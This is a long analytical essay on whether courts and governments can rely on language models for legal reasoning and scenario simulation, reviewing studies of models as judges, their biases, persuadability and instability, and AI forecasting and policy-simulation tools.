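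Two separate claims support keeping AI out of judicial reasoning. The first is that people will object to its use. Surveys and experiments could test this, and attitudes may change as people get used to AI. If litigants came to trust an accurate machine more than a tired judge, their trust would be a reason to use AI. The second claim is that a person facing prison or eviction is owed a hearing by someone who can understand what that means. This claim does not depend on accuracy or public opinion, so it would still hold if the tool were perfect.

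Neither claim is a strong reason to keep questions and hypotheticals away from a human judge. The tenant still speaks to a person, and a question such as "could this tenant manage the stairs?" may make the judge listen more carefully. Sumption himself thinks AI can be invaluable for managing huge volumes of material in complex fraud cases. He wants judges to check AI-generated material for nuance, context and moral sensitivity as well as accuracy, so he assumes they will use some of it.

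Long delays can also undermine the legitimacy of courts. India has about 50 million pending cases, according to The Free Press Journal's *Using AI In The Courts* (2026), and a litigant who waits a decade for judgment has good reason to feel unheard. This is a stronger reason to use AI for scheduling and translation, which all but the strictest rules allow, than for legal reasoning. A tool that gives a judge more questions to consider could easily make each case take longer. The Quebec signatories warn that checking AI output can cancel out the time it saves, and Sumption expects ministers to be disappointed by the gains.

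### Dividing the work between judge and machine

One proposal in legal scholarship takes a middle course between a ban and close collaboration by dividing tasks cleanly between people and AI. AI would take over well-defined jobs that do not need a judge's expertise, such as transcribing hearings or removing names from published judgments. Where a task would otherwise closely mix human and AI work, lawmakers or courts would have to decide openly which of the two should do it.

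AI assistance that is woven into a judge's reasoning can turn into delegation that no one authorised. A court that would not let an untested system decide cases might still let it advise a judge, because it assumes the judge will catch the system's mistakes. If the judge approves most of what the system suggests, the system is in effect deciding cases, after less rigorous testing than an official replacement for the judge would have faced. Courts also tend to want help with tasks that people do badly, which are often the ones where people are worst at spotting a machine's errors.

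The Quebec guidelines are meant to separate description cleanly from judgment. AI may restate what a witness said and in what order, but only the judge may select what is relevant, decisive or credible. Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies legal design, agrees that AI should not do the judging but calls this line unworkable. In *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026), he argues that the line rules out using AI for its strength, which is pointing out inconsistencies. He also complains that judges may not give a tool their notes or confidential material, which leaves little for it to work on. According to the guidelines' own checklist, very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories.

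Shniger is right about summaries. Any summary of three hours of testimony has to leave things out. If the software omits a passing remark that a neighbour carried the tenant's shopping upstairs, it has treated the remark as irrelevant, but the judge is supposed to decide what is relevant. A chronology works better because the judge chooses the facts and the software only puts them in order.

Work on hypotheticals could be divided in a similar way. Software would generate the cases before the hearing, both parties would see and add to them, and the judge would answer them without seeing any analysis from the model. That would deal with the objection about the record and most of the objection about personal decision. It would not fully protect independence, because whoever chooses the cases still influences the result, for example by including an ambulance but not a racing bicycle, though the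 parties could add the omitted case. Under the Quebec checklist, this use would probably still be inadvisable.

A clean division gives each whole task to the better performer, so it loses the cases that only the other would have got right. In the earlier invented example, it produces 80 correct decisions, while a judge who could tell when the tool was wrong would reach 94. Supporters of a clean division expect real judges to fall well short of 94.

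## Whether a model's own legal analysis deserves weight

In two concurring opinions in 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit argued that judges may treat a language model's answer as one piece of evidence about what legal words mean, alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation.

The first case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, involved a landscaper who installed a ground-level trampoline in a customer's garden. A child was hurt on it, the insurer refused to cover the claim, and one question was whether the work counted as "landscaping". Newsom found that dictionaries didn't settle the question, so he asked two chatbots, and both answered yes. The court decided the case on another ground. In *United States v. Deleon*, the question was whether a robber who points a gun at a cashier has "physically restrained" the cashier, which increases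 the sentence. Newsom asked three models what the phrase means, ten times each. The 30 answers differed in wording but shared a core meaning, and Newsom found the variation reassuring because ordinary speakers vary too.

The best argument for this view is that models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary writing, so their answers should roughly reflect how people use words. Dictionaries define "physically" and "restrained" but seldom the phrase "physically restrained", and surveying the public costs far more than querying a model a few times. Newsom did not want models to decide cases, and he acknowledged that lawyers might keep rewording a question until they got the answer they liked.

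Some experimental evidence supports giving weight to a model's legal analysis. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked GPT models whether bicycles, skateboards and other objects count as vehicles under a rule like Hart's ban on vehicles in a park, and the answers matched those of human respondents reasonably well. But Brandon Waldon and colleagues found that slight changes in wording often produced markedly different answers to legal questions. Asking the same question 30 times would not expose that problem, because it only tests whether a model answers the same wording consistently.

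Deciding what a word means is also only a small part of most cases. The best evidence on whether models can analyse a whole case comes from experiments that researchers ran first on judges and then on models.

### Following the law

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, an appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In the case, a trial court had convicted a general of aiding atrocities committed by an army the general had supplied. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that the general had directed the help specifically at the crimes.

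The experiment varied the precedent and the portrayal of the general, though legally only the precedent was supposed to matter. Some participants received a precedent that did not require the prosecution to provide this proof, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the others received one that did. The general either showed remorse and later worked for reconciliation, or was unrepentant and ridiculed the tribunal.

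GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It tended to follow the precedent, and the general's character made no significant difference. The judges tended to respond to his character rather than the precedent. When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction of the remorseful general, GPT-4o upheld it every time, compared with about 91% of the students and about 40% of the judges. Legal scholars would call the model and the students formalists, who decide by the legal rule alone, and the judges realists, who are also influenced by facts and aims outside the rule. No judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons.

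Posner and Saran doubt that this makes GPT-4o the better judge, because its decisions resembled the students' and few people would want students as judges. That argument is not conclusive, since experience can teach judges bad habits as well as good ones. But the experiment is also weak evidence that the judges were wrong. The judges had only an hour, the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, and the general's remorse could arguably be relevant to intent. Some of their behaviour also looks like noise, since they upheld the remorseful general's conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversing it.

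When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with other models and settings, the models still resembled the students more than the judges in 12 of the 14 repeats. A few models responded to the general's character. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues about his character because it read summaries of the longest documents. This is puzzling because, by their own account, the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

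The general's character affected GPT-4o's answers when the researchers asked it to evaluate the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, but not when they asked it to decide the appeal as a judge.

### The capped damages case

War-crimes appeals are not typical work for a judge, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 on a more ordinary case that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger suffers severe injuries in a car crash while a friend is driving. A court values the passenger's pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law, the passenger would receive the full amount, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

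Klerman and Spamann varied three features of the case, each with two options, which makes a 2×2×2 design with eight versions:

- **The court.** Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, which points to the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both friends lived.
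- **The location.** Either the accident happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
- **The sympathetic party.** Either the passenger or the driver came across as more deserving, through details such as working as a paramedic or dealing drugs.

GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and followed the law in all 200 decisions, while the judges followed it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. The table combines the sympathetic and unsympathetic versions.

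| Court | Accident | Friends' home | Law that should apply | Judges who applied it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 |

When the law gave the passenger the full award, 23 of 33 judges (70%) applied it, but only 9 of 28 (32%) did when it imposed the cap. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges declined to apply the cap because they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person two-thirds of the compensation. The groups are too small to be sure, but the explanation is plausible, since 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind.

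Posner and Saran also question whether the South Dakota standard has one right answer. Judges applying it consider where the injury and the conduct happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. A judge who weighs those factors and chooses the state of the accident is arguably using the discretion the standard gives. Legal realists would go further and argue that judges who bend the law to avoid an unjust result are doing their job. On that view, a model that never does this could endanger the rule of law.

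But discretion does not explain all of the judges' departures from the expected answer. In the South Dakota versions, 14 of the 26 judges who departed from it made a plain mistake by treating the friends as living in different states. The driver had moved after the accident, but the legal test is where people lived when it happened. GPT-4o often made the same mistake.

The fairest comparison is probably on the Wyoming rule, which leaves little room for discretion. Ten of the 13 judges who had to apply it (77%) got the answer right, compared with 100% for GPT-5. Those judges had 50 minutes and no clerks. So GPT-5 probably has an advantage on questions with a definite answer, but that advantage may be much smaller than in the headline figures.

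Among the other models in the study, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and GPT-4o 90%, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each scored 50%. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota decision right and every Wyoming decision wrong, apparently because it always chose the state where the friends lived. It would have scored 100% if the researchers had tested only South Dakota law. GPT-5 switched correctly between the two states, which is good evidence that it was applying the relevant law.

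### When the law has changed

GPT-5 also had every relevant statute and precedent, so it did not have to find the law, which is one of the hardest parts of legal analysis. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the damages cap in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment. If a judge asked a model about a similar crash today without supplying the law, the model would have to account for that ruling on its own.

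Models can get legal analysis wrong while sounding certain. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Meta AI and Perplexity (a search tool that retrieves current web pages) on 60 contract disputes under Indian law. Ten of the disputes concerned specific performance, in which a court orders someone to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Indian judges used to have wide discretion over whether to order it, but a 2018 amendment made it the normal remedy, with exceptions.

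In the two categories on forming contracts, the tools scored between 80% and 100%. In the category affected by the amendment, ChatGPT scored 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. Each tool rated its confidence from one to ten. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least nine occurred in 19 of the 60 cases for Meta AI, nine for Perplexity and four for ChatGPT.

John and colleagues suspect that decades of older judgments outweigh the recent amendment in the models' training data, but they could not look inside the models to check. Perplexity's web searches should also have helped it find the new law. The test also has flaws. It covered only ten cases, its prompt demanded a definite verdict, and India's Supreme Court had recalled one of its own rulings on how the amendment applies to older contracts. Still, a judge should not treat a model's stated confidence as evidence that it has applied current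 law.

### Using the average judge as the benchmark

No sentencing rule produces one correct number, so researchers need another benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence, using the judges' average sentence as the benchmark. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did, and every model came closer to the average than the judges did. The study suggests that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately.

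The consistency is attractive, because two people who commit the same crime shouldn't get very different sentences depending on who hears the case. The claim about accuracy is much weaker. Judges differ from one another, so most of them will be some distance from the average sentence across judges, while a model that gives typical sentences will be close to it almost automatically. A printed table of usual sentences for each crime would also be close, so closeness to the average doesn't show that a model judges well.

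A model can beat the judges on the study's benchmark and still be further than they are from the correct sentence. Suppose three judges give four, six and eight years. They miss their average of six years by 1.3 years on average, so a model that gives seven years beats them because it misses by only one. But if the correct sentence is five years, the judges miss by about 1.7 years on average and the model misses by two. The study defends its benchmark as conservative on the grounds that a model which beats the judges is closer to any plausible correct sentence, but this example shows that it may not be.

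(A model that gave exactly six years would do at least as well as the typical judge whatever the right sentence was. But that is an advantage of averaging, and a court could get it by averaging several judges.)

Two cases are also too few to show whether the models adjust properly to unusual facts. A typical sentence would be too harsh for a defendant with a rare and compelling reason for leniency, but a judge who recognized that reason and gave a lighter sentence would score poorly on this benchmark.

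### Better advocates win more often

The capped damages case is also limited because Klerman and Spamann wrote both sides' briefs and nobody varied how well either side argued, although in real cases one side often has a better lawyer.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested AI models as judges in 15 real appeals from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States. The original judges had disagreed in each appeal, so competent lawyers could plausibly support either side. Four AI models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, then read the facts and one argument from each side and chose a winner. The experiment included about 24,000 trials.

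Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so a judge unaffected by advocacy would rule for each one about half the time. Persuadability is the distance between an advocate's win rate and 50%, so an advocate who wins 75% of the time gives a score of 0.25.

Every judge model was persuadable. Across all pairings of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairings, it won 63% to just over 90% of the time.

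Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they let each model decide from the facts alone and then gave it the facts again with an argument for the opposite side only. The table shows results for five of the judges. (Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last two columns.)

| Judge model | Stronger advocate's win rate in the most lopsided pairing | Verdicts changed by swapping the order | Verdicts changed by a one-sided argument |
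| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner 3.1 | 87% | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-5 nano | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the five models, looks the hardest to persuade in the first column. But the other columns show that changing the order of the arguments reversed most of its verdicts, which suggests that it couldn't tell which argument was better. A court that measured only the win rates might choose the worst of the five models.

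Being open to persuasion is not a fault in itself, because hearing both sides is pointless if neither can change the judge's mind. If the stronger advocates won by raising better legal points, the models were partly doing what judges should do. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence for this. An advocate given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat a copy of itself without the summary in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin.

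But the judge models also seem to have responded to something that trained readers did not value. The models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments ranked it as the weakest. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the pairs, so their rankings may be unreliable.

Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, notes that nobody knows whether real judges would be more or less persuadable in the same situation, so the results do not show that models are worse than judges. But they show that in a close case a model's verdict partly reflects who wrote the briefs. A judge who treats that verdict as independent support for the better-argued side is therefore counting the advocacy twice.

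### Order and prestige

Some influences on a model's legal analysis have no legal merit. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases and asked them to rate the defendant's guilt from one to ten. The evidence within each case stayed the same, but the incriminating part came either first or last. In some trials the model also gave a provisional rating halfway through. The researchers compared the results with an earlier experiment on Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people.

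The table shows how much higher the average final rating was when the incriminating evidence came last.

| Who rated the defendant | One rating at the end | Extra rating halfway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 points | 1.80 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 points | 0.60 points |
| People | 0.84 points | 1.77 points |

GPT-5.2 was much steadier than GPT-4o or the people, which suggests this problem is shrinking. Better instructions helped less. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect by about a third of a point, but asking it to act as a legal expert or to be ready to justify its rating made no reliable difference.

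The direction of the bias, which the judge and the tool share, matters more than its size. The earlier example, in which a judge and a tool could together reach 94 correct decisions, assumed that their mistakes were unrelated. If both read the prosecution's evidence last and both lean towards a guilty verdict, their agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is correct than it seems.

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested whether status and victimhood influence five models from 2025. In an employment discrimination case, the models awarded between 1.6 and 3.1 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company. The human benchmark was three times as much, so most of the models did better than people. However, a wealthy employer might have to pay more for legitimate reasons. An expert witness's university had much less influence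 on the models than on people.

The models matched people less closely when judging victims. People rate someone's moral character about half a point higher on a nine-point scale after that person has suffered a wrong, such as a classmate breaking their tablet. The models' ratings rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points. The study was small, with ten runs per prompt, and the answers varied widely. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

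Irrelevant details probably have more influence when the law constrains the answer less, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that sympathy for a party did not affect GPT-5's answers. The capped damages case had only two possible answers and a legal test for choosing between them, while Liu asked for sums of money and ratings of character, which no rule limited.

### Do newer models still waver?

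In 2025, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme reported that leading models often gave different answers when asked the same legal question repeatedly, some on up to half of the questions. Because the study tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, the finding is now mainly of historical interest.

Later models are steadier in that narrow sense. When Suttle and Lillis had models judge cases from the facts, without arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned its usual verdict in at least 95% of trials, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in roughly 90%. These were hard cases, and a third came from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection. The two studies measured stability differently, but the improvement looks substantial.

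A different kind of instability persists in models from late 2026. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on refund, warranty and other claims under written policies. They chose 65 close calls, which one model sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Before it decided each claim, they showed the model three near-copies of the claim with a few facts changed.

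In one example, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers amenities that do not work but excludes minor inconveniences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first saw other cases with no decisions attached. It approved the refund six times out of six after seeing trivial complaints, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, but never after seeing serious ones, such as a flat with no running water.

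The same contrast appeared in all six Claude and GPT models that Yao and colleagues tested. Seeing near-copies that deserved approval made the models 13 to 41 percentage points less likely to approve the original claim. The effect also occurred in more capable models. It reached about 41 points in both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the largest models from each company in the study, when the near-copies changed only the facts that made the claim a close call.

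When the near-copies included recorded decisions, smaller models tended to copy those decisions, but the largest models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not. They apparently applied the written policy themselves, though the surrounding facts still changed how serious the complaint looked.

The researchers studied refund claims rather than court cases, and they deliberately chose claims that could go either way, so the effect would probably be much smaller in a clear case. But the near-copies closely resemble a judge's hypotheticals.

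### How a perfect score can hide a persuadable model

A model could follow the law 200 times out of 200 and still change its verdict when one side gets a better advocate. A hypothetical scoring scheme shows how. Suppose the model adds up the points for each side and chooses the higher total, and an excellent brief earns three points more than a poor one.

In the capped damages case, the law might favor one side so strongly that the model gives the right answer whoever writes the briefs. In a divided appeal, the two sides' legal positions might be so close that the better brief determines the model's answer.

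Repeating the divided appeal 25 times would not reveal this. If the briefs stay the same, the model will probably give the same answer each time and look as reliable as it did on the easy case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave very stable verdicts when it read only the facts, but swapping the order of the arguments changed 18% of its verdicts.

Posner and Saran checked whether GPT-5's result depended on their instructions. They told it that it was taking part in an experiment and that they had chosen the details deliberately, and it still scored 100%. They did not test whether giving one side a much better brief would change the result, though it might not have on a question with such a clear answer.

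A model's analysis deserves most weight where the law is settled and the judge has supplied it in full, which is also where a judge needs the least help. In a contested case, the model may still produce a good argument, which the judge can assess on its merits as if a lawyer had made it, but the model's favorable assessment of that argument adds little.

### When the judge writes the facts

Hypotheticals make the problem worse, because the user supplies the facts as well as the question. A judge inclined to uphold the fine on the electric scooter might ask a model about "a motorised machine travelling past a playground", while one inclined to overturn it might describe "a commuter on a scooter no wider than a pushchair". Both descriptions could be accurate, but each judge has unintentionally favoured one side and may then mistake the model's agreement for an independent opinion.

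Arguing with a model is not a reliable way to check its legal analysis. When Suttle and Lillis presented a one-sided argument as a reply to the model's own earlier verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55% of trials, compared with 11% when the earlier verdict was not in the conversation. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict slightly less often when the earlier verdict was in the conversation (11%) than when it was not (17%). So a judge who pushes back may learn more about how readily that model changes its verdict when challenged than about the law.

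When a judge tests several variants in one conversation, the model's answer about each may also be influenced by the others. An electric scooter may seem harmless compared with a delivery lorry and dangerous compared with a toy car, much as ten minutes of hot water looked adequate compared with none. The judge can reduce this effect by testing each variant in a separate conversation and comparing the answers afterwards.

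Even then, changing one fact may change more than the judge intended. George Gui and Olivier Toubia have pointed out that language models fill in missing context, so changing one detail of a scenario can also change what they fill in. If the judge replaces the scooter's rider with a paramedic, the model may answer as if there were an emergency. A different answer would then seem to show that the rider's occupation matters, when the assumed emergency made the difference. The judge can reduce this problem by stating the important facts in every version, but has to know which facts those are.

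A judge can test a model's answer by rewriting the facts as the losing side would describe them, changing their order and asking again in a new conversation. An answer that stays the same is less likely to be a product of the wording, although it could still rest on outdated law. If the answer changes, the case may be close, and the judge can look for the detail that changed it. That detail may be more useful than either answer, because the judge can ask both parties about it at the hearing.

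## Whether simulated scenarios can guide executive decisions

An official using a model to decide whether to evacuate a town before a flood has nothing comparable to the statutes, precedents and opposing briefs that a judge can use to check a model's legal analysis. There may also be no settled right answer. Two competent governors with the same forecast can reasonably choose differently if one wants to avoid any deaths and the other worries that people will ignore the next warning after a false alarm. Officials also find out late how a decision turned out, and they see the results only of the option they chose.

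Most objections to AI in judicial reasoning apply only weakly to executive decisions. A governor doesn't have to decide from a record, owes nobody a hearing on each point, and can take advice from anyone. Whether governments should use simulated scenarios therefore depends mainly on how good the simulations are.

Forethought, a research group that wants society to be better prepared for advanced AI, makes the optimistic case in *Design sketches* (2026), an outline of possible AI tools. Scenario planning helps people see what might happen and what would drive different outcomes, but it usually takes facilitated workshops and a lot of expert time. If AI greatly reduced the time and effort required, officials could use it for ordinary decisions too. Forethought argues that a tool could be valuable even without strong evidence of accuracy, as long as it led people to consider possibilities they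 would otherwise have missed.

### How a simulation would work

The tool in Forethought's sketch would run hundreds of simulations in ordinary language. For the governor's flood, it would work roughly like this:

1. The governor's staff describe the situation and the proposed action, such as ordering an evacuation at nine in the evening. The tool asks about missing details, such as how many buses are available. The staff can fix each detail or let it vary between runs.
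2. The tool identifies the main actors and forces, such as residents, the police, the bus company and the rain, and researches them if necessary.
3. The simulation moves forward in steps. At each step, language models decide what the actors do, as if they were players in a role-playing game. A "game master" system then judges the combined effect, such as how many residents have left and whether the roads are jammed.
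4. The tool runs the whole scenario many times. The runs differ because the models' answers vary and because the staff left some details open.
5. The tool analyses the runs and reports how often each outcome occurred and which turning points mattered most. The staff can then ask what would change if, say, the buses arrived an hour earlier.

If an evacuation plan succeeds in 70 of 100 floods simulated by an AI tool, telling the governor that it has a 70% chance of success would be a mistake, because the simulations come from the tool's assumptions rather than from a sample of real floods.

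Suppose the evacuation succeeds in 90% of the runs in which the main bridge stays open and 40% of those in which it closes. The game master closes the bridge in 40% of runs, so the overall success rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. But if the county's engineer thinks the bridge has an 80% chance of closing, the same simulation gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%.

More runs would make the governor's estimate more precise but would not correct a wrong assumption about the bridge. With 100 runs, chance alone could easily move the result by nine percentage points in either direction, and with 10,000 it would rarely move it by more than one. Forethought acknowledges that systematic biases in the game master "would contaminate everything downstream".

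Comparing two options is somewhat safer, since an error that affects both equally may cancel out. But an error about the bridge would distort the comparison too, because the bridge matters far more if the governor evacuates than if the governor waits.

The turning point is probably more useful than the percentage. Once the governor knows that the result depends on the bridge, someone can inspect it. But this only works for turning points the simulation includes. If the staff don't think of the dam upstream and the models don't generate it as a factor, it will be missing from all 10,000 runs.

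### Quick scenarios and virtual stakeholders

Some of the early work in government uses language models to write scenarios rather than simulate them. In the OECD's *Instant Scenarios*, two staff members of the intergovernmental organisation, which advises on economic and public policy, describe preparing for strategy meetings when they had "minutes, not weeks". They listed the relevant organisations and outside forces themselves, then used seven prompts in turn to ask a chatbot for the organisation's objectives, the changes that might disrupt them, four contrasting stories about the future, and questions about current strategy based on each story.

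The staff members recommend using such scenarios for informal discussion among critical colleagues and disclosing the use of AI. They say "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you". But two of their prompts ask AI for the most important or surprising changes that could disrupt the strategy, and choosing those changes is much of the thinking in a scenario exercise. They advise users to add to the lists from their own research, but people with only minutes to spare may not have done any.

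*Human–Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, by Picavet, Maroni and colleagues, describes a larger version that an Australian state government piloted, using language models to process documents and generate scenarios. According to *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a summary from the Queensland University of Technology, the pilot cut staff hours by 60–70% and costs by about 60%, and produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four.

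These figures are about cost and quantity. Eight scenarios are better than four only if the extra ones contain something useful that officials would have missed. The summary also suggests using models' hallucinations to explore extreme outcomes. That is reasonable in a workshop where everyone knows the stories are fictional, but an invented detail could easily end up in a ministerial briefing as fact. Picavet and colleagues conclude that human experts need to validate the output.

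The American research organisation RAND has tried using a language model to criticise a policy as well as write it. In *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), the model plays virtual stakeholders, people or groups with an interest in the policy. Each one evaluates a draft against its own concerns and suggests changes. The model accepts the changes that improve the draft overall, then the stakeholders evaluate the new version, and the cycle repeats. The method imitates metaheuristics, algorithms that look for a good solution through a series of small improvements.

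RAND tested the use of simulated scenarios to draft a strategy for reducing violent crime. The resulting strategy was more detailed and better aligned with evidence than the one the model produced when simply asked for a strategy. RAND describes the project as a very small pilot and says that such drafts are suited only to starting a discussion.

That limit seems right, because the procedure improves the draft only as simulated stakeholders judge it. A simulated shopkeeper might welcome more police patrols, while real shopkeepers might fear that patrols would drive customers away. Repeated revisions could then suit the simulated shopkeeper better without bringing the draft closer to what real shopkeepers want. The simulated objections would be more useful as questions to ask real shopkeepers.

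### Simulating an evacuation

A university's emergency team changed its procedures based on a simulation. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with the team. The final version simulated about 13,000 people leaving a graduation ceremony in a stadium. GPT-4.1 generated each person's intended destination and messages, while fixed rules controlled movement and collision avoidance. A conventional crowd model therefore determined much of what a game master would otherwise have had to judge.

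The first version simulated 100 students reacting online to a campus lockdown announcement, because the officials were worried about misinformation. But the officials doubted it would be useful, since they could not get enough messages from real emergencies to check it. The researchers and officials switched to graduation, which happens publicly every year.

The officials soon noticed gaps in the simulation. One asked about people with disabilities, who might need an exit with a ramp. Another pointed out that students would look for their families. The researchers watched the real ceremony in May 2025 and found that more than half of the attendees were family or friends, and that the worst congestion was near the family seats. They added families to the simulation. The officials then judged that it matched their experience of an ordinary exit, including the roughly 20 minutes it took.

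Next, the researchers simulated severe weather and a bomb threat. The officials had first considered moving the volunteer coordinators who direct the crowd, but this hardly changed the evacuation time. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time for 80% of people to leave by 23% in the severe weather scenario. An official suggested another exit behind the stage, but the team dropped the idea after it proved less efficient in the simulation.

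The officials adopted separate procedures for different emergencies and trained coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is confined to one place. They submitted the proposal for a new exit for formal feasibility review.

The simulation's match with the real ceremony is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had revised the simulation after watching that ceremony. Predicting the next ceremony would be a better test. The ceremony was also calm, and people may behave very differently when they think there is a bomb. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe a real emergency, and they did not test whether the changes made anyone safer.

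Still, the officials seem to have used the results sensibly. They quickly adopted changes to training and procedures, which are fairly easy to reverse, and asked for further checks before altering the stadium. The simulation's mistakes also helped, because the missing ramps and families prompted officials to mention things that had not come up in interviews. A more polished simulation might prompt fewer such comments. Li and colleagues found that when the simulated surroundings lacked detail, the agents' realistic behaviour made it harder for officials to see the simulation's limits.

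Li and colleagues expect such simulations to work best where officials can observe a recurring normal situation, control what they want to change, and discuss results in practical terms. Their examples include disruptions to public transport and seasonal demand for hospital beds. They are more doubtful about using simulations for long-term climate adaptation, national security and online misinformation.

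### Checking a simulation before the future arrives

Nobody can fully check a simulation of 2030 until that year, and even then a single outcome proves little. A failed evacuation does not show that a 70% forecast of success was wrong, since the forecast included a 30% chance of failure. Researchers need many such forecasts to see whether about 70% come true, but governments rarely repeat a major policy that often.

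A scenario tool can be backtested by running it on past situations whose outcomes are known, but the model's training data may include those outcomes. For example, a model asked to plan for an epidemic as of early 2020 may have been trained on accounts of how the epidemic went. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research showing that models instructed to ignore later events behave differently from models that were never trained on them. For similar reasons, *AI forecasting in 2026* expresses distrust of backtest-based claims that AI has beaten the best human forecasters.

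Forethought suggests using models trained only on text from before a certain date. That would remove most of the leakage of later information, but a good result from such a model might not hold for the one a ministry uses. History also shows only what followed from the policy the government chose.

With enough data, researchers can estimate what would have happened without a policy. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for crowdsourced fact-checking on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The researchers fitted a statistical model to activity before each of five policy changes and projected how it would have continued. They counted a policy as having caused an increase or decrease if actual activity was more than 20% above or below the projection. Language models and 12 people then tried to predict these results using only information from before each change.

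This is a promising way to score policy forecasts, but the answers it scores against are themselves estimates. The researchers chose the 20% threshold after checking how it would divide the answers, and all 40 questions come from the same five policy changes. The method also needs regular measurements from before and after a policy, which are harder to get for a war than for a website.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) examines real national policies and whether an outcome would have risen, fallen or stayed about the same without them. Getting the direction right would be useful, but a minister usually also needs to know the size of the effect.

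Another reply is to score the tool on near-future events, which it cannot have read about. Forethought hopes that a good record on the parts of scenarios that people can check soon would justify some trust in the rest. It also expects better forecasting to improve the game master's judgments.

### What AI forecasting records show

AI systems are now very good at ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The best system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of future events.

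The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison relies on human forecasts that are two years old. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute also lists the old baseline as a limitation and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

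*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a forecasting contest run by Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the 2026 contest.

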